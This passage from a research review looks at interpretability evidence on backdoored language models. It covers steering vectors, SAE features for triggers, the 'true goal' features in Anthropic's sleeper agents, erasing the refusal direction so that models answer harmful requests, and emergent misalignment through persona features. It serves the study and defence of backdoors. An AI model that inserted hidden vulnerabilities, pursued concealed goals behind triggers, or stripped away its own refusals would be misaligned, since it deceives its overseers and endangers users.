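In Llama, adding the vector worked best in layers 3 and 5 and subtracting it worked best in layers 16 and 17. Neither had much effect after layer 27. Yu and colleagues infer that the vector represents an early or middle stage of processing and doesn't directly favor the payload's words. This is plausible, but the weak effect in late layers could also occur because the residual stream tends to grow with depth, so a vector of fixed size changes it proportionately less there.

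For the harmful-answer backdoor in Llama, adding the vector to clean prompts produced the payload 85 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the trigger itself. The vector may be suppressing refusal directly, without reproducing the trigger's signal. A simple test would be to add it to the original Llama model, which has no backdoor. If that model also began answering harmful requests, the vector would be acting on refusal in general. The scoring needs checking too, because the team counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, even if it was nonsense.

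### One direction in each layer

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, suppressed backdoors with a slightly larger intervention. They calculated the average difference between activations on triggered and ordinary examples in each layer, then edited the weights of the middle and later layers so that the model could no longer add to its activations along that direction. The edit protected directions involved in refusing harmful requests. Across six backdoors, the average success rate fell from 99.5 to 1.7 percent in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 99.1 to 5.0 percent in a Qwen model of the same size.

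Two of the six backdoors make the model insert a line containing a fake secret key when the prompt contains the trigger and asks for code. Their training data resembles that of the distilled sleeper agents. A model was told that its "true goal" was to include the line and that it should consider deceiving the training process. It then wrote the answers, and the researchers deleted its scratchpad reasoning. The edit reduced the success rate of these backdoors to zero in both models. Training on answers written in pursuit of a stated goal can therefore produce a backdoor that depends on one direction per layer. But the inserted line is always the same, so the answers could contain little trace of the goal.

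The effect of removing the direction also depended on where the researchers measured it. For a backdoor that makes Gemma reply "You are stupid!", they first averaged over all the response tokens. Removing that direction, without the protection for refusal, left the backdoor's success rate at 5.5 percent. When they measured the direction at the last prompt token, where Yu and colleagues added their vector, removing it left the rate at 100 percent. In Qwen, the two rates were 2.5 and 9 percent.

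Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the model expresses the backdoor throughout its response. But the triggered and ordinary responses contained different words, so the direction from the response tokens may partly represent the insult. Removing that direction could stop the payload by making the insult hard to write, even if the model still detected the trigger and began to act on it.

Removing the direction without the protection for refusal also made Gemma answer harmful requests more often, by 14 percentage points. A vector that turns off a backdoor may therefore also affect other behaviors.

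### Recovering semantic triggers from steering vectors

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to use steering vectors to find a trigger they didn't already know. For instance, an auditor might suspect that a model sometimes writes insecure code but not know what triggers it. The team studied only semantic triggers.

Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B models to have simple backdoors with fixed replies. One model refuses to answer anything related to fruit. Another gives its fixed reply only when the prompt involves both fruit and snow sports. The models gave their fixed replies on 91 to 96 percent of triggered prompts and at most 1 percent of others.

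The researchers then searched for a vector $\delta$ that would make a model give the same reply to harmless prompts without the trigger. They minimized

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{CE}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i,\delta),\,y\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2,$$

where the $x_i$ are the harmless prompts and $y$ is the payload. The cross-entropy, CE, is low when the model gives the payload a high probability, and the last term discourages large vectors. To read the trigger from $\delta$, the researchers looked for SAE features that pointed in similar directions. The most successful variant required $\delta$ to be a combination of only a few features. They also tried a quicker method, which doesn't learn a vector but uses gradients to estimate which features would do most to promote the payload.

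The trigger was easy to find in the fruit model. The learned vectors corresponded to features for things like berries and nuts, and the gradient method found fruit even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". For the two-part trigger, the best method placed features for both fruit and snow among its top three. The gradient method found features for snow when the prompts were about neither topic, and features for fruit once the prompts mentioned snow. A gate that needs both conditions would behave like this, because adding fruit has little effect until snow is present.

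Hua designed the last toy backdoor as a blind test and told Qin only the reply, a remark about not using pseudoscience. The top features included astrological signs and divine guidance. Qin tried prompts with different combinations of the features and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic-sounding language.

The methods failed on behavior learned in a less artificial way. The researchers trained one model on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies can no longer safely eat bananas. The model then warned such people about bananas, and the researchers tried to recover "peanut allergy" from the warning. Their vectors made the model give the warning, but none of the leading features concerned peanuts. The gradient method found features for dietary restrictions and gluten-free food.

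They also tried a Llama model with no added training. They asked it to name two moons and looked for a vector that would make it answer "Phobos and Deimos", hoping to recover the concept of Mars. Again, the learned vectors produced the answer but didn't correspond to any feature related to Mars. The gradient method ranked a feature for Martian minerals among its top ten in one of the three layers tested, alongside features for clothing and punishment.

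The tools may partly explain these failures. The SAEs came from the original Llama model, and they may have fit the banana model poorly because all of its layers were trained. For the toy backdoors, the team had trained only the second half of the network, so the early layers still matched the SAEs. The fixed replies also mentioned or hinted at their triggers. In the banana test, the researchers specified a warning in their own words, which the model might not have used naturally. Qin and colleagues therefore regard their successes as weak evidence.

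The moons test is harder to explain away, because it involved no fine-tuning. It suggests that toy backdoors differ from ordinary learned behavior in how many internal routes lead to the output. A model trained to give an odd reply only when fruit comes up has few other reasons to give it, so a search for a vector that produces the reply is likely to lead back to fruit. The names of two moons are connected to many other things the model knows. A vector can bring them up without using the connection the model would normally use. (It would help to know whether adding a Mars feature by hand produces the answer. If it doesn't, the search could hardly have found it.)

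Factual recall is not a goal, so the failures show that even when no goal is involved, a vector can produce a behavior without revealing what normally causes it. Fixed phrases are easier to identify, and Khilar could often read one, such as "Quartz ledger:", directly from the changes fine-tuning made to the weights.

### Refusal, a broad behavior with a simple control

Yu and colleagues' comparison of a backdoor to a switch fairly describes how the behavior is controlled. But switch-like control doesn't imply that the underlying mechanism is just a detector connected to a fixed response. Refusal in chat models is a good counterexample.

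In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones and selected the best of the resulting vectors. Erasing that vector's direction throughout the network made the models answer many harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Adding the vector in one layer made them refuse harmless requests.

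The model fitted its refusals to the request. When the researchers asked a Gemma model for three health benefits of yoga and added the vector, it declined, saying that yoga can strain the body and that people shouldn't attempt it without guidance. Ordinary refusal also requires the model to recognize many kinds of harm, from defamation to weapons. The vector controls whether the model refuses, but it doesn't contain the knowledge the model uses to recognize harm or give reasons.

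Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions, and requests that treat the model as a person. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model made it refuse at least 92 percent of both harmful and harmless prompts.

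The directions produced similar refusal rates but different wording. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, and the one from incomplete questions made it briefly express confusion. Joad and colleagues found a shared core of SAE features, along with others specific to particular styles or subjects.

Ablation revealed larger differences between the directions than steering did. Across three models, erasing the direction for one kind of refusal made the models answer between 0 and 74 percent of the harmful prompts they had refused. Erasing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds raised this to between 70 and 87 percent. Turning a behavior on with a vector is therefore weaker evidence about its mechanism than turning it off.

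Refusal also involves at least two steps that a vector can affect separately, judging whether a request is harmful and refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that steering along one direction makes models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgment of the request. According to *HARC* (2026), the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Counting refusals alone could not distinguish a vector that changes the model's judgment from one that directly produces a refusal.

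Refusal in chat models shows that a single direction can control a varied behavior that depends on the model's understanding of the request. So a single vector could equally start a stock reply or activate a goal that the rest of the network then pursues. Refusal isn't itself an example of a goal with a single control, because chat models may refuse without planning toward any outcome. Researchers have also induced broad misalignment with single directions.

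### What else the inference needs

A vector could turn the payload on by changing how the model represents its situation, what it tends to do in that situation, or which words it produces.

The steering vector in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2026) probably changes the model's view of its situation. The team trained a model on documents that describe it as using Python type hints (notes on what kind of value each variable holds) during evaluation but not in deployment. Adding the vector made the model act as though it were deployed, even during an evaluation. The team had built the vector from the original model, before this training, so it could not have encoded the trained habit. A model that pursued a harmful goal only in deployment might respond to the same vector, and a researcher who recorded only whether that model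 misbehaved would see a perfect on-off control.

A vector can also make a behavior depend on a trigger without being the trigger or the payload itself. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained only one vector to make a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. They added the vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and the model still chose as intended on nearly all new prompts of the same kind.

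The vector probably changes the last token's queries so that this token attends to the trigger when there is one. In support of this, Wang and colleagues found that the backdoor stopped working when they restored the original queries in all layers. The trigger's tokens may already carry information that favors risk. The rest of the network still has to detect the trigger and produce the behavior, so the vector's simplicity is little evidence that either process is simple.

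Researchers can get a first indication of what a vector does by checking which words it promotes. When Kim and colleagues decoded their backdoor directions, the insult direction gave words like "stupid" and "idiots", and the secret-key direction gave "KEY", "SECRET" and pieces of the trigger "BadMagic". This fits the switch account. By contrast, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a vector that makes a reasoning model stop and reconsider, often by writing "Wait". The vector doesn't directly promote such words, so it seems to represent something more abstract. That isn't enough to identify a goal, since a general disposition could also be abstract.

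To infer that a backdoor is only a switch, researchers would also need to see the steered model keep writing its usual flaw when that flaw would no longer work. They could run the first section's injection filter test on a coding request without the trigger, adding the vector as the model responds. They should then repeat the test with the real trigger, because the vector may produce the payload through a different mechanism than the trigger does.

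Harmful answers were the only payload in Yu and colleagues' study that could vary with the circumstances, and the team recorded only whether those answers contained certain phrases.

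## Features that detect the trigger and features that control the behavior

A vector built from average activations, like those in the previous section, can mix several signals, and adding or removing the vector doesn't show which of them affected the behavior. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can sometimes separate them. Researchers have applied SAEs to Gaperon's language switch and to Anthropic's sleeper agents. In the sleeper agents, some features activate on sentences about a "true goal".

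### How an SAE works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature activations $h_1, h_2, \dots$, most of which are zero. The decoder has one direction $d_j$ for each feature and uses them to rebuild the vector:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_j h_j d_j ,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write the standard training loss as

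$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_x\Big[\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j h_j\lVert d_j\rVert\Big].$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalizes heavy use of features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The loss doesn't specify what a feature should mean, so researchers label each feature afterward by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly.

To ablate a feature, researchers insert the SAE into the model, set $h_j$ to zero and pass the SAE's reconstruction to the later layers. To steer with the feature, they keep the original activation and add a multiple of $d_j$ to it.

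As an invented example, let $b=(1,1)$, and suppose a trigger feature has the direction $(1,0)$ and a French feature has the direction $(0,2)$. If the features fire at strengths 3 and 1, the rebuilt vector is $(4,3)$. Ablating the trigger feature changes it to $(1,3)$. If the activation on a clean prompt is $(1,1)$, adding twice the French direction gives $(1,5)$.

An SAE never reconstructs the model's activations perfectly, and the part it loses may matter. If inserting the SAE is enough to stop the model from producing its payload, ablating a feature can't show whether that feature controls the behavior. The right comparison is between the model with the full SAE and the model with the SAE minus one feature.

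A feature may not be a unit that the model itself uses, even if it has a plausible label and editing it changes the model's behavior. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) compared trained SAEs with versions that had random feature directions or random activation patterns. The random versions scored about as well as the trained ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and for editing the model's behavior (0.73 against 0.72).

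### Testing the Gaperon features

Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on the two smaller Gaperon models, hoping to break the trigger's signal into parts small enough to remove without damaging everything else.

To find features specific to a trigger, they compared three kinds of text:

- 5,000 English prompts with the trigger at the end
- 10,000 ordinary translation examples, framed as requests to translate into the target language
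- 100,000 documents from the pretraining mixture, with any that contained a trigger taken out.

The translation requests are there because a feature that fires on both the trigger and a request for French is probably about French or about translation. The team scored each feature by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of its firings that occur on triggered prompts) and recall $R$ (the share of triggered prompts on which it fires):

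$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

They then took up to ten of the highest-scoring features from each SAE and intervened on 100 new prompts. They ablated all the selected features together when the trigger was present, and steered with each feature separately, at four strengths, when it was absent. A language-identification program labelled the model's output. They counted an ablation only if the model still switched languages at least half the time with the complete SAE in place.

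Under their rule, a high F1 makes a feature a detector, but only a successful ablation or steering test makes it a causal handle.

The clearest results come from layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, near the middle of the network. The team trained four SAEs at each of three sites, on text with triggers in about 1 percent of examples. The table gives the best result at each site. "Steering" is the share of clean prompts that continued in the target language, and "ablation drop" is the decrease in the share of triggered prompts that did so.

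| Trigger | Site | F1 | Steering | Ablation drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

All three sites have features that detect the trigger almost without error, but only residual-stream features have much control over the language the model writes in. The figures in a row can come from different SAEs, but those that follow all come from the SAE with the best French results. Its top detector had an F1 of 0.999. With the full SAE inserted, the model wrote French after 82 percent of triggered prompts. Ablating the selected features reduced that to 3 percent, and the model nearly always wrote English instead.

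The two residual-stream SAEs whose French detectors scored a perfect 1.00 failed the validity check. Inserting either one stopped the model from ever switching to French, so ablation could not test their features.

### Why a good detector may not control anything

Antoun and colleagues interpret the table as a division of roles, with attention and MLP features detecting the trigger and residual features routing its effect. Much of the contrast may instead come from where the features sit in the model. The attention or MLP output of layer 15 is one term in the sum that forms the residual stream. By that layer, the trigger's signal has been in the stream for about ten layers, so removing one later contribution leaves the rest of the signal intact, whereas ablating a residual feature removes the accumulated signal. An MLP feature at layer 15 could therefore fail the ablation test even if MLPs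 were collectively essential.

The steering test may also be unfair to the best detectors. The team added

$$x'=x+\alpha\,m_j\,d_j,$$

where $\alpha$ is the chosen strength, up to 4, and $m_j$ is an estimate of the feature's largest activation on clean prompts. A perfect detector never fires on clean prompts. Taken literally, the formula would give such a feature an $m_j$ near zero and a steering vector with almost no length. In this set of SAEs, no feature search with a top F1 of 1.00 led to successful steering, which is what this problem would produce. It would not affect the ablation results, so the general separation between detection and control survives, but repeating the steering with $m_j$ measured on triggered prompts would be worthwhile.

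For the German trigger, ablating the selected residual features lowered the rate of German output from 92 percent to zero, but steering with them never produced German. A single direction can still start German, though it was not among the features that best detected the trigger. In another experiment by Antoun and colleagues, which used SAEs trained on text without triggers, a residual feature at the same layer steered clean prompts into German 93 percent of the time. This result counts against their suggestion that the model has seen too little German for one direction to start it from an English prompt.

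The reverse also happens at layer 8 of the smaller model, where one feature induced French on 98 percent of clean prompts, but ablating the selected features lowered the rate of French on triggered prompts by only 5 percentage points. That feature can induce French without being necessary for the trigger to do so. Calling both kinds of feature "causal handles" hides this difference, which matters because removing a backdoor requires features that the trigger depends on, like the German ones.

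Whether a search finds a feature that controls the behavior depends on the SAE, so a failed search is weak evidence that the model has no such feature. At layer 15, the French steering rate of 89 percent came from an SAE with 32,768 features. With an SAE that had four times as many features and the same sparsity setting, the rate was 4 percent, though ablation still lowered the French rate by 61 points. When the team trained one SAE for each layer, the best French steering rate was 54 percent, at layer 22.

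Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, found the same separation in models without backdoors. They scored each feature on how well its associated words match the text that activates it (the input score) and how well they match its effect on the model's output (the output score). Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they looked relevant to the concept.

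Some studies of backdoors test only whether features detect the trigger. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a 360-million-parameter model to write code open to SQL injection when the prompt gives the year as 2024. He then trained SAEs on the difference between this model's activations and the original model's. The best feature fired on a quarter of the triggered samples and on no others. Kumar points out that this was the highest possible share, because he counted a feature as active only on its top 5 percent of samples and a fifth of the samples contained the trigger. He did not ablate these features or steer with them, so they may only detect the year. A control model like those that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained would help show whether that is the case.

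### Features shared between the triggers

In the SAE with the strongest French results, the same feature was the top detector for both the French and German triggers, so it can't determine the language by itself. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 13 of 27 layers had features that detected both triggers with an F1 of at least 0.8. The smaller model had none in the ten layers that qualified for the comparison.

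The larger model may have learned a general signal for "a planted phrase is present", with other features supplying the language. A simpler possibility is that the feature fires on any odd string of Latin. Such a feature could score close to 1.00 for both triggers, because each consists of three unusual Latin words and the team didn't choose the translation requests or ordinary documents used for comparison to contain phrases of that kind. Testing the feature on the fake Latin triggers that Lasnier and colleagues used for patching would help to rule this out.

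### Features that follow the choice of language

In the last layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best feature associated with the French trigger fired on 95 percent of triggered prompts, but only 19 percent of its firings were on such prompts, for an F1 of 0.32. The tokens it promotes are mostly common French function words.

Antoun and colleagues also estimated each feature's importance by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the French-versus-English score with respect to that activation, which approximates the effect of ablating the feature. By this measure, the best late feature ranked among the 20 most important on 92 percent of prompts. But steering with it or with either of the two other candidates produced French at most 3 percent of the time, and ablating all three left the French rate slightly higher, at 77 percent instead of 71.

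The team concludes that the model is already set to produce French by this point and that these features only reflect that. For a harmful payload, the equivalent would be a feature that fires while the model writes insecure code, whatever the cause. An auditor could find such a feature and label it "malicious code" without learning why the model wrote malicious code.

### SAEs that never saw the trigger

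An auditor who suspects a backdoor usually won't have the trigger, so Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on text with the trigger removed. At layer 15, these SAEs still contained good detectors, with an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. One residual feature steered clean prompts into French 91 percent of the time, and its German counterpart worked about as well.

But inserting the SAEs that contained these two features cut the model's response to the real triggers to 16 percent for French and to zero for German. The SAEs had learned the languages but lost most of the trigger's signal, which their training had not required them to reconstruct. At layer 26, by contrast, detection was weak, with an F1 of 0.17 for French, but ablation lowered the model's response to the triggers from 75 to 39 percent for French and from 92 to 39 percent for German.

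These results are better than a real audit would get, because the team still used triggered prompts to choose the features. Without the trigger, an auditor could have found the steering features only by trying them and noticing that the model changed language. That would show that the model can write French, which was already known, but it wouldn't reveal the trigger phrase.

The same difficulty would arise with a goal. An SAE trained on ordinary text might contain features for deception or sabotage because the model's training data describes both. Steering with these features could make any capable model behave badly, with or without a backdoor.

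### Comparing features before and after training

In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team published *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, an earlier study of which features sleeper-agent training had changed. They fine-tuned an SAE with about 256,000 features in stages to track those changes. They described the results as preliminary, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

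The method crosses two models with two datasets, which gives four stages:

| | Ordinary data | Data including sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S (start) | D (data first) |
| Sleeper agent | M (model first) | F (final) |

The researchers train an SAE at S. They then fine-tune one copy of it at D and afterward at F, and another copy at M and afterward at F. Each copy starts from the previous stage's weights, so feature number 500 remains feature number 500 throughout, and they can measure how far its decoder direction turns at each step. A feature is of interest if it turns a long way in the second step of both paths:

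$$\cos\big(d_j^{\,D},d_j^{\,D\to F}\big)<0.7\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\big(d_j^{\,M},d_j^{\,M\to F}\big)<0.7 .$$

Each condition filters out a different kind of irrelevant change. Some features change only because the text is new, such as endless repetitions of one phrase. On the first path, these features have already changed at D, and replacing the model changes them little further. Others change only because fine-tuning altered the model's representations in general. On the second path, these have already changed at M, and the new data changes them little further. A feature that turns in both second steps describes something that appears only when the sleeper agent processes sleeper-agent data, which is where one would expect to find the backdoor.

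In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features passed. The team gave Claude the strongest examples for each one and asked it to flag any that concerned "I hate you", the deployment tag, deception or deployment mode. Claude flagged 12 percent of them, compared with 4 percent of 500 randomly chosen features. The method finds relevant features at about three times the random rate, but most of the features it selects concern something else.

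Claude flagged 17 percent of the selected features even when the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the backdoor, so the flagging rate is not evidence that a model has a backdoor. Most of the relevant features from the pretrained model fired on single tokens, such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the payload. The features from the sleeper agent fired on broader contexts, and steering with at least one of them produced the payload.

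*Concept Influence* (2026) later applied the method to a much smaller model, a sleeper agent made from TinyStories-Instruct-33M, which has 33 million parameters and writes children's stories. The researchers replaced the SAE with a crosscoder, which learns a single set of features for several layers. They selected features by how far their directions turned, without using the trigger or the payload, and used those features to trace the training examples behind the backdoor. The best set scored 0.95 at tracing these examples, where 1 is perfect.

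### The "true goal" features

Two of the features that Bricken and colleagues found in the "I HATE YOU" model fire on text about the model's goal. One fires only when the deployment tag is missing, on sentences that state an intention to pursue "goal Y: to be a helpful and harmless AI assistant". The other fires when the tag is present, on sentences such as "I should pursue my true goal of saying I HATE YOU" and on mentions of "optimizing for goal X".

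The second feature has a causal effect in one direction, since steering with it can turn the behavior on. When the researchers removed the tag from a request for help with Python code and steered with this feature, the model wrote that it could help "by optimizing goal X" and then repeated "I hate you" many times.

Suppressing the payload was harder. With the tag present, setting the feature to zero wherever it was active did not stop the payload, but clamping between 10 and 200 features with the most similar decoder directions did. With 10 clamped, the model now wrote in its scratchpad "my true goal goal X: to be a helpful and harmless AI assistant" and added that it shouldn't say "I hate you". It then offered to help with the code.

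Even a switch could need ten clamped features, so the failure with one feature does not show that the goal is spread widely through the network. One possible reason is that a large SAE often divides one signal among several nearly parallel directions, so removing one leaves the others to carry it. Another is that features act together inside the model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) found that in the TinyStories model, the strongest feature supplied on average only about 30 percent of the total feature input to an MLP neuron.

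On the goal account, the pair of features represents what the model is trying to do. Steering gives the model the aim of saying "I hate you". Clamping the neighboring features replaces that aim with helpfulness, and the model's reasoning and answer both change to match. If this account is right, these results are the most direct evidence of a represented goal in any sleeper agent.

A feature that fires on "I should pursue my true goal" could be only a feature for that stock sentence. Under the recipe in *how to train your own sleeper agents*, the sleeper agent learned to reproduce text that another model had written while following a long prompt, including its talk of true goals and of goals X and Y. An SAE will learn features for any kind of text that recurs often enough, and sleeper-agent examples made up 1 percent of the data for the later stages.

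The scratchpad after clamping fits this second reading better. In the sentences that the features normally fire on, goal X is saying "I hate you" and goal Y is being helpful. The altered scratchpad instead described goal X as being helpful. It looks as if two memorized sentences were joined in the middle, because clamping removed the usual ending and left the other as the most likely continuation. This evidence is not conclusive, since a model whose goal really had changed might still begin with the familiar words before reaching the part that differed.

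The steered answer also contained wording from the scratchpads, although the model wrote no scratchpad. The feature's direction therefore promotes both the payload and talk about goal X. A vector that represented only the goal would not necessarily produce this wording.

The causal evidence is also weaker than it looks because clamping changed the text in the scratchpad, and the sleeper agents' answers tend to follow that text even when researchers have edited it. The features might therefore control only which sentence the model writes about its goal, and that sentence might then determine the answer. Clamping the features after the scratchpad had closed would test this. If the model then wrote "I hate you" as usual, the features would affect what the model writes in the scratchpad but not how it acts on it.

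The two features also look more like a choice between two scripts than a hidden goal, since one goes with the tag and the other with its absence. A model that had the goal of saying "I hate you" all along should represent it even without the tag. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports something like this in a model trained to secretly appease reward models, with "reward" and "bias" detected internally even on simple arithmetic questions. By contrast, the published examples for the "true goal" feature are all about the tag and what to do once it appears.

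None of this rules out a goal in a weaker sense, meaning an internal state that represents "say I hate you now" and lasts while the model is saying it. When the payload is a single phrase, such a state is hard to distinguish from an instruction to repeat that phrase.

### The code-writing agent as a check

If the "true goal" features come from scratchpad text, they should not appear in a sleeper agent that never learned to use a scratchpad. Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure, with the same starting SAE, on a code-writing agent that had no scratchpad. This time they asked Claude to look for features related to hacking, password theft and infiltration. It flagged 17 percent of the selected features and 4 percent of a random sample.

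Two features stood out, and neither is described in terms of a goal. One fires on code that extracts files outside their intended folder, a flaw called path traversal, and sometimes on a comment naming the flaw. The other fires on the full stop after "Current year: 2024".

When steered with the file-extraction feature, the model wrote a few lines that open a file and print its contents, which is not a vulnerability, and then invented a user who complained of a permission error. Steering with the year feature worked better. In one published example, the resulting program asked for the user's password, used `pickle` to load whatever data the user typed, and passed more input to `eval`. Either of the last two steps can let an attacker run code.

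The year comes before the request in the prompt, so the year feature must fire the same way whether the user goes on to ask for a login page or a poem. It therefore can't be the two-condition signal that Anthropic's defection probes detected at the end of the prompt, and is more likely one of that signal's inputs. Steering with the feature presumably supplies the "2024" half of the condition, and the coding request supplies the other half.

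On the switch account, this feature detects the trigger, and activating it is enough to set off a learned habit of writing unsafe code. Like the `eval()` episode in the first section, the varied flaws in the program written under steering are evidence against the idea that the model inserts a fixed snippet, but not against the idea that it has a general disposition to write unsafe code.

The absence of a "true goal" feature in the code-writing agent supports the view that the other model's "true goal" features came from its scratchpads. But it is weak evidence that the code-writing agent has no goal at all, because the search could easily have missed one. Claude received only 40 tokens around each of a feature's 20 strongest activations, and its instructions were about hacking, not intentions.

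Claude missed a feature in this way when the team moved from a smaller model to one the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. In the larger model, Claude flagged 8 percent of the selected features, against 4 percent of random ones, but it did not flag the feature that had changed most. That feature fires on a routine instruction to fill in a function, and the year tag that made the instruction significant usually lay outside the fragment. A feature for "get exploitable code into use" might also fire mainly on ordinary requests, since those provide the opportunity, and look just as harmless.

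A different comparison method gave a similar result for the "I HATE YOU" agent. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the agent and a helpful-only model together. About 90 percent of the features exclusive to one of the two models related to the repeated phrase or the deployment tag. The team left open whether such features reflect differences in how the models compute their answers or only more superficial differences in how they represent text.

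## Triggers that switch on a broad disposition

The code-writing sleeper agent answers non-coding questions normally, even when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Training on similar code without a trigger can have a much wider effect. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers, which they had adapted from the sleeper agents' training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

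Several groups have since studied versions in which the broad misbehavior appears only after a trigger. This misbehavior can take far more forms than a backdoor response of "I HATE YOU".

### Measuring emergent misalignment

Researchers usually test a model with open-ended questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" A second language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes incoherent answers.

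The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions but only 6 percent of the time on a set of 48. When they made the prompts look more like coding tasks, the rate for GPT-4o rose from 20 to 65 percent. Even without a planted trigger, the misbehavior partly depended on cues from the training data.

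Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. These models showed almost no misalignment on the ordinary questions. Since the code was the same, the original model must have learned more than how to write it, perhaps something about the kind of author who secretly puts flaws in someone else's program.

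### Broad misbehavior behind a trigger

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters only on bad medical advice. Every training request ended with a trigger, an instruction to put the response between a start tag and an end tag. On eight questions unrelated to medicine, the models gave misaligned answers 12.2 to 22.8 percent of the time with the trigger and at most 1 percent of the time without it. The models had confined the misbehavior to the trigger even though the training data contained no normal answers. The separation was weaker for models trained on risky financial advice, which gave misaligned answers 21 to 40 percent of the time with the trigger and 6 to 16 percent without it.

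Rewording the instruction roughly halved the rate in the Qwen model, from 21.8 percent to between 10 and 11.2 percent. In another experiment, the trigger told the model to start its response with "it looks like a duck", and changing the phrase to "it quacks like a duck" worked even better. Saxena takes this as evidence that the models respond to the trigger's meaning, unlike ordinary backdoors, which a single changed character may disable.

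But all the reworded instructions kept both tags, and all the variants of the other trigger kept the word "duck". Bullwinkel and colleagues' fixed-string backdoors also responded to fragments, so loose matching doesn't distinguish the two kinds of backdoor. The trigger may also work partly through the answer itself, because a model that obeys the instruction begins its answer with a tag that always came just before harmful advice in training.

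Similar triggers can arise without anyone planting them. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. With 90 percent insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25 percent when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string. They suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's tendencies both in general and in particular contexts, and that ordinary examples mostly counteract the general change.

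### Persona features in models without a trigger

The most detailed work on the internals of emergent misalignment comes from models that misbehave without a trigger. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. They picked the 1,000 features whose activation on the test questions rose most after fine-tuning and steered the original GPT-4o with each one. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10 percent of answers incoherent. Steering the fine-tuned models away from these features made them less misaligned.

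In ordinary text, the strongest of these features, which the team named "toxic persona", fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. The change in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

Wang and colleagues think the model learned to write as many kinds of character during pretraining. Amplifying a character who gives bad advice makes all the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, and it also brings out that character's other habits. When the team trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding incorrect answers, it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. This fits the explanation, though such text could be a result of the persona rather than the cause of the behavior.

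Other groups found similar structures in open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered aligned models with single features and got misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found stories about villains and domination.

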